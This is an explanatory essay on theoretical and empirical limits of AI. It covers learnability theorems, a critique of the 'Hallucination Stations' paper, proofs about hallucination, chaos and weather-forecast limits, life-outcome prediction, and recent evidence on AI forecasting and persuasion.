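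Even when learning will eventually succeed, it may be impossible to compute how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no program can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP tasks in general, although a computable bound exists for the simplest, one-layer programs. A general computable bound would make it possible to decide whether any two C-RASP programs always give the same answer, which is undecidable. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives upper bounds on how many training strings are needed. The bound grows exponentially with task size for a family of parity tasks, but only polynomially for checking whether a letter appears more than a given number of times. These upper bounds don't prove that parity needs so many examples, but in experiments transformers generalised much better on the counting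 tasks.

Results like these are easy to overstate. In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) uses the TC0 ceiling to argue that a pure transformer can't learn to interpret sentences built from nested parts, such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". Evaluating such sentences at every depth is as hard as any problem in NC1, so the conclusion follows if TC0 is smaller than NC1 and the assumptions about the learner hold. But it concerns unlimited nesting, and Wei notes that people rarely nest structures more than five deep and that a leading benchmark stops at twelve. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from learning to interpret every sentence anyone will ever say.

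### *Hallucination Stations*

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) drew much broader conclusions from a simpler argument. It claims to show that language models, and agents built on them, can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity or check whether others have done them correctly. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote the paper with his son Varin. It received little attention until January 2026, when Wired reported on it and other outlets followed.

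The argument starts from the work a model does to produce a token. Attention compares every position with every other, so a prompt of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, takes a number of operations proportional to *N*² × *d*. Sikka and Sikka reason that the model can't correctly do a task that needs more operations than that. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They cite the time hierarchy theorem as proof.

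The count of *N*² × *d* operations doesn't fit the paper's evidence well. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations when the model Llama-3.2-3B processed 17 tokens. With *N* = 17 tokens and *d* = 3,072 numbers per token, *N*² × *d* is less than a million. Nearly all the work was multiplication by the model's 3.2 billion parameters, at about two operations per parameter for each token. The measured figure could replace *N*² × *d* in the argument, which requires only that the work per token be fixed.

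Even with the paper's own formula, the theorem fails for tasks of moderate size. If *n* is smaller than both *N* and *d*, then *n*³ is smaller than *N*² × *d*, and the model has more operations available than the task needs. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with *n* rows and *n* columns, which takes about *n*³ steps by the school method. But writing out the two matrices takes at least 2*n*² tokens, and by the paper's formula, a single pass over a prompt that long takes at least 4*n*⁴ × *d* operations, far more than *n*³.

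A more basic mistake is to compare the work for one token with the work for a whole task. In yonkeltron's forum thread *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compared this to arguing that a computer chip can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each tick of its clock. A chip that runs for more ticks does more work, and so does a model that writes more tokens. The time hierarchy theorem limits what a machine can do in a given total time, and it shows that some problems take too long to solve in a single pass. But the results of Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model can solve every problem in P, including those that take *n*³ steps, if it may write a number of tokens that grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

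Sikka and Sikka said that "intuitively" they didn't believe it would help for models to write out their reasoning. One reason they gave was that the basic operation is still the same, which is true but doesn't limit how many times the model can repeat it. The other was that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks, citing a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger puzzles. This second reason has some merit, since a task that takes 2ⁿ steps soon exceeds any budget as n grows. But that is true for every computer, and a token budget is a practical limit that a company can raise.

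Their claim about checking has similar problems. They argue that if solving a problem takes *n*³ steps or more, then checking a solution must take at least as many. As hwayne pointed out, checking is often much easier than solving, which is what makes NP interesting. This is also true of matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that multiplies the matrices and the proposed answer by a random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results, which takes about *n*² steps. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so after 20 tests the chance that it has passed all of them is below one in a million.

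The paper's best example is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. An agent must confirm that a route is the shortest possible, and Sikka and Sikka assume that it has to compare all of the about 10¹⁷ routes through 20 cities. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route through any 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, which takes an ordinary laptop a few seconds.

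An agent can also avoid writing out those 400 million steps by writing a short program, running it and reading the result, as coding agents routinely do. The agent then consists of a transformer and an ordinary computer, so a limit on the transformer alone doesn't determine what the two can do together. The paper acknowledges that several models working together can do more than one model alone, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that one agent can't check another's work.

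In his interview with Wired, Vishal Sikka said of language models that "there is no way they can be reliable" and agreed that people should forget about AI agents running nuclear power plants. But Futurism reports that he also said that the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" and that developers can overcome it by building components around the model. Most commercial agents already have such components.

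## What can and cannot be learned from data

Even a machine with unlimited time and the right design can fail if its examples don't determine the answer. A learner that has seen 2, 4 and 8 may expect 16, because each number is double the one before. But 14 also fits, because the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6. Thinking harder about the three numbers won't show which rule is right. David Hume discussed this problem of induction in the eighteenth century, and computer scientists have since proved theorems about it. Some people cite these theorems as proof that no machine can learn everything, or that language models will always make things up.

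### No free lunch

Suppose a yes-or-no question has only three possible inputs. A learner sees the right answers for inputs 1 and 2 and has to predict the answer for input 3. There are eight possible sets of answers, and the table shows how two simple learners do on each of them. One predicts that input 3 has the same answer as input 2, and the other predicts the opposite.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | "Same as input 2" | "Opposite of input 2" |
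|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |

Every learner is right in four of the eight rows. The rows come in pairs that agree on inputs 1 and 2 and differ on input 3. A learner has seen the same examples in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same prediction in both and is right in exactly one.

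The same argument works for any number of inputs. In the 1990s Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. This result is called the *no-free-lunch theorem*, and it means that even the best neural network does no better on this average than random guessing.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, dispute some engineers' conclusion that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. They argue that the theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible problem, and that almost all of those problems are pure noise. They measure how noisy a problem is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program. Most strings have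 no program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

Real data differ from random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to label standard collections of images and tables, and used them to compress the lists of correct labels. The compressed lists were much smaller than the originals, even counting the size of the network. This would almost never happen with random labels.

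Data from different subjects also seem to share some of this structure. The researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and advert clicks as pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new rows. GPT-3, an older language model, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and language models with random, untrained weights had a similar preference. Learners like these do well because the problems people care about tend to be simple too.

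The theorem is correct, but it matters only if the problems are a random sample of all possible problems. Guerzhoy made a similar objection to the proof that human-like AI is unlearnable.

Data can have structure that is not learnable in practice. A short program containing the secret key can reproduce the output of a good cipher, but a learner without the key has no practical way to predict that output.

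### Identifying a language and generating it

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a negative result about learning a language from examples. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on. It never sees strings from outside the language, and it isn't told whether a guess was right.

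Gold proved that no learner can succeed in general, even with simple families of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a version of the proof that uses integers instead of sentences. The candidate languages are all the sequences with a fixed step. Some have a starting point, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, and others continue forever in both directions.

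The opponent counts up from 0 until the learner guesses "every number from 0 up". The learner must eventually guess this, because it would be the right answer if the opponent counted up forever. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards from where it left off until the learner guesses "every number from −1 up". Then it shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer was "all whole numbers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

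Kleinberg and Mullainathan then changed the task from naming the language to producing new strings that belong to it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and hasn't appeared yet. This is easy with the number sequences. A learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely say 11, 14 or 17, because every candidate containing 5 and 8 also contains those numbers. It doesn't need to know whether the step is 3 or 1, or whether the sequence has a starting point.

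In "Language Generation in the Limit" (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner shown examples from an unknown language on a list of candidates can eventually produce only new strings that belong to that language. The list can be infinite, but each language on it must be infinite, and the learner must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. Simply using the first candidate that fits the examples so far can fail, because that candidate may contain the whole true language and many other strings. No example will ever rule it out, so the learner may keep producing strings outside the true language.

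After *t* examples, their method considers the first *t* candidates and picks the last one that both fits the examples and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that fits. It then produces a new string from that candidate. Any candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain all of it eventually drops out, when an example appears that the candidate lacks. Once all of these have dropped out, the true language always meets the condition, so the method picks either the true language or a later candidate inside it. In both cases, the new string belongs to the true language.

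The method may lose variety by drawing on smaller and smaller parts of the language, like a student of English who says "very good", "very, very good" and "very, very, very good" forever. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner must give up variety to produce only valid strings. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas later settled the question for a large family of language models. They proved that for most collections of languages, no model in the family can cover the whole language without also producing invalid strings.

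Neither Gold's theorem nor the new one is about efficiency. If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough. If it is infinite, there is no limit on how many examples the learner may need, and the learner can't tell when it has begun to succeed. Gold's theorem doesn't imply that a machine can't learn to write grammatical sentences from examples alone, because it defines success as identifying the language, which speakers of a language don't need to do.

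### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A generator can have many acceptable outputs, but a user who asks a factual question usually wants one particular answer. Several researchers have tried to prove that language models must sometimes give false answers.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if it gets any input wrong. The paper then uses diagonalisation, the method behind the halting proof. It lists the models and defines the correct output for the first input to differ from the first model's output, the correct output for the second input to differ from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one input wrong. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so further training doesn't help.

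In a stronger version of the proof, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models. The hundredth model is therefore wrong about every question from the hundredth onwards.

But the proof defines the "truth" to differ from the answers of every model on its list. A program outside the list does get every answer right, because the procedure for constructing the correct answers is itself a program. For example, if the list contains every program that runs in polynomial time, computing the correct answers must take longer than that. The proof shows that no model can be right for every possible truth, which is close to the no-free-lunch theorem. It can't show that a model must be wrong about a particular fact, such as whether a shark is a mammal.

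Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in the real world too, because their formal world is part of it. At most, this shows that models will be wrong about questions like the ones in the proof. Their definition of hallucination is also unusually strict about abstention. Each question has only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output.

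The halting problem provides a less artificial example. A model forced to answer "yes" or "no" to every halting question will be wrong infinitely often, just as a termination checker would be. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that was wrong only about questions number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make only six mistakes in the first million. So it doesn't follow that errors on infinitely many inputs are "pervasive rather than exceptional", as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

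### Never being wrong and answering often

These results change if abstention doesn't count as a mistake. The useful question then, as with termination checkers, is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) addresses this question with a classical result about pairs of sets that no program can separate.

Here is a simple case. Suppose that `answer(p)` is a system's reply to the question "Does program `p` return 'yes' when given its own text?" The system may reply "yes", "no" or "don't know", and it always replies eventually. Now consider this program:

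```
opposite(p):
    if answer(p) = "yes":
        return "no"
    else:
        return "yes"
```

When `opposite` runs on its own text, a reply of "yes" or "no" is wrong, as it was with `contrary`. A system that is never wrong must therefore reply "don't know". But then `opposite` returns "yes", so the question had a correct answer that the system failed to give.

Imamura's own example is mathematical proof. For any consistent set of axioms to which Gödel's theorem applies, no program that always finishes can output "yes" for every statement the axioms prove and "no" for every statement they disprove, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that searches through every possible proof can do this only because it runs forever on statements the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

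This limit is fundamental, but Imamura notes that it adds nothing new to the theory of computation and doesn't estimate how often real systems make mistakes. It also doesn't apply to some subjects, including arithmetic with addition alone, which is also an exception to Gödel's theorem. Like `contrary`, `opposite` contains the whole system it defeats, so the theorem doesn't show how often a careful system would have to abstain on the questions people actually ask.

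### Facts that appear only once

Language models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with undecidability, such as getting birthdays wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit on how often some models must make such mistakes. Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that training a model to predict text accurately leads to hallucination even if the training data contain no errors.

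Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If someone removed one of the 1,000 statements at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the text no longer contained that birthday. So if another statement arrives from the same source, the chance that it gives a birthday the model has never seen is also about 20%. (Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed this estimate, which statisticians still use.)

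The theorem assumes that the model is *calibrated*, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how common those statements are in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in that text. Nothing in the text indicates which of 365 dates goes with an unfamiliar name, so almost all of those statements will be false, and the model's error rate will be nearly 20%.

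More exactly, the error rate is at least the share of facts seen only once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. A model can avoid the errors by being badly calibrated. If it only repeated birthdays from its training text, it would never be wrong, but it would give those birthdays 100% of its probability when they make up only about 80% of the source. That miscalibration of about 20 percentage points would reduce the limit to zero.

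The theorem also applies only to arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts. A model can work out 17 × 24 without having seen it, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that can look up a birthday online, because that model isn't relying on its training text.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues extended the result to answering questions and counted "I don't know" as a valid reply. Errors remain because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text. But this applies to a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further and can teach it to abstain more often. A program that answered only the questions on a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

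According to the 2025 paper, the errors survive this further training because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess loses about 0.99 points on average. The termination contest also penalized wrong answers heavily, and every model in it scored better when it abstained after giving conflicting answers.

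Changing the tests may not be enough, because in experiments Imamura cites, many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. But this preference is a practical limit, and a company that cared enough about accuracy could accept annoying some users.

### Learning how a system changes

In the learning problems above, more data generally helps, even if the learner can't tell when it has enough. But in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko proved that for some problems in science, a growing supply of perfect data doesn't guarantee that a method will ever settle on the right answer.

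They study systems that change step by step according to an unknown rule *F*, so that a system in state *x* is next in state *F*(*x*). The learner sees pairs of states, each with the state that followed it. *F* may be very complicated, so many researchers study measurements of the system instead. If *g* is a measurement, such as temperature, the Koopman operator *K* turns it into the same measurement one step later:

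(*Kg*)(*x*) = *g*(*F*(*x*))

*K* has the advantage of being linear, so applying it to the sum of two measurements gives the sum of the separate results, however complicated *F* is. The disadvantage is that there are infinitely many possible measurements. The aim is to find the operator's *spectrum*, a set of numbers that describe the system's rhythms and rates of growth or decay. If a measurement is multiplied by the same number λ at each step, λ is in the spectrum. For monthly data on sea ice, one such number represents the yearly cycle of melting and freezing, and others represent slow decline.

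Colbrook and colleagues proved that no method can learn the spectrum of every system in certain well-studied classes, even if it can keep refining its estimates forever as data arrive. These classes include continuous, reversible motions of a disc that preserve area, and smooth, reversible rules on the numbers from 0 to 1. Methods that make random choices can't guarantee a better than 50% chance of settling on the right answer for every system in such a class. This doesn't mean that methods fail on half of all real systems.

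The proof uses an opponent much like Gold's. The opponent waits until the method's estimate is close to the right spectrum for some system. The method has seen only finitely many measurements by then, so the opponent can alter the system in a way that agrees with all of them but changes the spectrum drastically. If the method never adjusts, it is wrong about the altered system. If it does, the opponent makes another alteration inside a smaller region, and so on. The alterations shrink, so together they define a single legitimate system on which the method switches between two answers forever.

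More computing power would not remove the obstacle. The result holds for any type of computer, including an imaginary one that calculates exactly with infinitely long decimals, so it doesn't depend on the Church-Turing thesis. It also holds if the learner can measure each state to any precision.

Colbrook and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that it may be unclear when a learner has enough data. In many systems, the average of a series of energy readings eventually approaches the true average, but there is no general limit on how long this takes, so an average that looks stable may still be far off. The second is that temporary behaviour can be hard to distinguish from permanent behaviour.

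A learner can overcome each problem if it is given certain information about the system in advance. If it is told how far apart one step can move two nearby states, it can calculate how much data it needs for a given number of measurements. If the system preserves volume, as idealised frictionless systems do, the learner can calculate how far its estimate might be from the true spectrum. When both conditions hold, the researchers' method is guaranteed to approach the right answer and gives a limit on its error at each stage.

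When less is known about a system, learning requires several infinite processes in a fixed order. For example, the learner might have to collect unlimited data about ten measurements, then unlimited data about twenty, and so on. No rule for increasing the amount of data and the number of measurements together works for every system.

| What the learner knows about the system | Infinite processes needed |
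|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and there is a known limit on how far one step separates nearby states | 1 |
| Only one of these | 2 |
| Only that it changes continuously | 3 |

Nobody can complete an infinite process, but when an estimate requires only one, more data keeps bringing it closer to the truth. When it requires two or three, a scientist has to stop the first process early and has no general way to know how much this affects the estimate's accuracy.

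Changing the goal helps here, as it did with languages. Even for smooth systems that preserve volume, no single process can determine whether a system has any non-constant pattern that repeats exactly. But a single process can find patterns that repeat approximately and check how good the approximation is.

The researchers used this approach to forecast Arctic sea ice from satellite records that began in 1979. They kept only the patterns with small calculated errors. For forecasts more than a month ahead, their model predicted where there would be open water better than both IceNet, a neural network with 44 million adjustable numbers, and SEAS5, a leading physics-based model. Their model trained on a laptop in under a second. The comparison covers 2012 to 2020 and uses IceNet's published results, so it doesn't show how the method compares with newer networks.

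Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their systems may also help explain why chatbots drift into false statements in long answers. The University of Cambridge repeated the suggestion when it announced the paper, but none of the theorems is about language models.

A system that is hard to predict can still be learned from data. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) reports that several models can fit the behaviour of a non-chaotic system exactly, so data can't show which is right. But only one model fits the behaviour of the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos.

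## How far chaos and noise limit prediction

Learning the rule that governs a system doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, because a forecaster also has to know the system's present state. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers printed to three decimal places instead of the six the machine had stored. After a couple of simulated months, the same program produced weather that bore no resemblance to the original run. This sensitive dependence on initial conditions is the main feature of chaos.

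### A formula for forecast range

Even a very simple rule can be chaotic. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop anything before the decimal point. Two starting numbers that differ by 0.001 give these sequences:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| From 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |

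The gap between the two sequences doubles at each step, and by step eight one sequence can't be used to predict the other. This happens even though the rule involves no randomness and we know it exactly.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average. An initial error ε becomes about ε × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If the largest error a forecaster can tolerate is Δ, the forecast is useful for a time

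*T* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Suppose errors double every 1.5 days, which makes λ about 0.46 per day. A forecaster who measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3 degrees can forecast about 7.4 days ahead. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add about 15 days, because the error would need about ten more doublings to reach 3 degrees. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 15 days. Forecasting a whole year ahead would require measurements more than 10⁷¹ times more accurate than the original ones.

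The arithmetic is the same as for faster computers and the 2ⁿ search. A better AI system can reduce ε by estimating the present state more accurately, and it can correct mistakes in the forecasting model, but it can't change λ, which is a property of the system being forecast.

The formula allows forecasts any distance into the future if the initial error is small enough. It applies only to forecasts of the system's exact state. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day three years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

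### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict than this formula suggests. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Suppose, to use round numbers, that an error takes four days to spread from motions 500 km across to motions 1,000 km across, two days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. However small the motions in which the error starts, these times add up to less than eight days. Measuring finer detail therefore gains less and less time, and no improvement in measurement can extend the forecast beyond eight days.

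*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect. In simpler kinds of chaos, errors of every size grow at the same rate. If the atmosphere works as Lorenz argued, the limit is fundamental, and no computer could overcome it.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) explain in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that the two-week figure has a different origin. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz later acknowledged that his own 1969 model lacked some processes that affect the limit. Newer physics-based models have given slightly longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

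Forecasters now also use neural networks trained on past weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that these networks rival the best physics-based models after training on about 40 years of records. An earlier estimate was that learning to forecast from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but it assumed a much cruder method, searching the records for a day that closely resembles today.

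Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, GraphCast, to find out whether any starting state would give a good forecast beyond two weeks. They ran GraphCast from the recorded weather at 732 times in 2020. They compared each forecast with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly. They repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

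The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns had practical skill for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim concluded that, from some starting states, large-scale weather is predictable for about a month.

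This method can't be used for forecasting because it requires the future weather as an input. Finding such a starting state in advance would also require very high precision, because errors in GraphCast double about once a day and so grow about a billionfold in 30 days. 32-bit numbers were too coarse for adjustments over much more than two weeks, so the longer runs needed 64-bit arithmetic.

Some of the adjustments must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults, because they helped a different network much less. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

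In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and instead adjusted the network to fit each stretch of weather. Across 36 starting dates, this reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the network separately for each day reduced it by 87%. When such different corrections fit a known outcome about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that any of them is right. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their earlier result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

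GraphCast may also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, which is supposed to cause the limit. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce it, and in 2026 they found the same in several other learned models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this in their own networks. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by several orders of magnitude within a day or two, so making them even smaller added little time to the forecast. In the learned models, errors grew at the same rate whatever their size.

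Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the effect, while the version with one-hour steps came closer to reproducing it but gave useful forecasts for only 2 days.

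A long forecast in a model without the butterfly effect can't by itself show that the atmosphere also lacks the effect. Vonich and Hakim replied in their earlier paper that they had compared their forecasts with real weather. If small errors quickly ruined large patterns, no starting state should have produced an accurate long forecast, so perhaps small motions affect large ones only weakly. But this reply assumes that the long forecasts are more than an elaborate fit, and Vonich and Hakim now doubt that.

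*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) suggests that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, and that slow, large-scale patterns can be predicted further ahead. This is plausible, since some slow parts of the climate, such as sea ice, are predictable more than a month ahead. Their predictability doesn't establish that day-to-day weather can be predicted that far ahead.

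The limit on weather prediction is a property of the atmosphere, so no forecasting model could change it. The experiments can only change the estimate of that limit, and so far they have made it less certain without establishing a longer one. Better models and measurements could still add several days, since 9.3 days is well short of even the traditional estimate of two weeks.

### Predicting people's lives

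Nobody has equations for a person's life, so λ can't be calculated. Statisticians instead talk about *irreducible error*, the part of a prediction's error that remains however good the predictor, given the information available. If a forecast is a probability and the outcome counts as 1 or 0, then on average:

squared error = irreducible error + (forecast − best possible forecast)²

If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 chance of heads, which has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who always says 0.5 has an error of 0.25, of which 0.04 was avoidable. A forecaster who knows only how often the coin lands heads can't get below 0.21, but one with a fast camera filming the coin in the air might do much better.

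The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well competitors could predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Researchers had followed the families since the child's birth and collected thousands of facts about each one by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave competitors these data, along with the age-15 outcomes for some families, and scored their predictions for the others. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

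*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best predictions of six life outcomes "were not very accurate". On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four. These were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model that used four facts about each family. The choice of technique made little difference, and the teams tended to make large errors on the same families.

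This suggests that better analysis of the same data wouldn't have helped much, but it doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible in general. A few thousand families is a small sample for a learning method, and the surveys may have missed facts that mattered. Salganik and colleagues conclude only that there are "practical limits" in some settings.

### The claim that people are already near the limit

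The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a bolder claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argued that many tasks have a high irreducible error, which they defined as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They proposed forecasting and persuasion as examples.

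They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The claim is that forecasting errors can't fall below some floor and that trained people have nearly reached it. Hardly anyone would dispute that a floor exists. Whether people are near it can be tested, because if AI systems make clearly smaller errors from the same information, people weren't near the floor.

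### Forecasting contests

AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting contests, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

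On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

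A LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is not normal technology*, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or about to be. That is premature for forecasting. The humans in the cup weren't necessarily the world's best, and the prediction was mainly about teams with tools. Only some of the questions were geopolitical, and luck could have affected the result of a single four-month contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament wins to "exhibition results".

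If trained people are near the floor, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving, so the tie in July fits the claim. It would also fit if AI were passing the human level and still improving. A clear and growing lead over expert teams on geopolitical questions would refute the claim. Nobody has shown such a lead yet, but the speed of improvement during 2026 makes one easier to imagine.

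### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion shows a larger advantage for AI, but it is less directly relevant to the claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

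Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. AI moved them a further 4.6 points. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Further coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, didn't significantly improve their results.

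Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

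In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

None of this tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to £1. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. In the donation experiment, they found no lasting effect after about four and a half months.

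But the results count against part of the reasoning behind the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. In these conversations, speed and length together accounted for essentially the whole gap. Expert persuaders weren't near any limit on how far a text conversation can change someone's opinion, at least temporarily. Narayanan and Kapoor said they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience, so they could perhaps count slow typing as one. That would make the prediction consistent with the results but much less informative, since real AI systems don't have to type slowly.

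### Controlling what one can't predict

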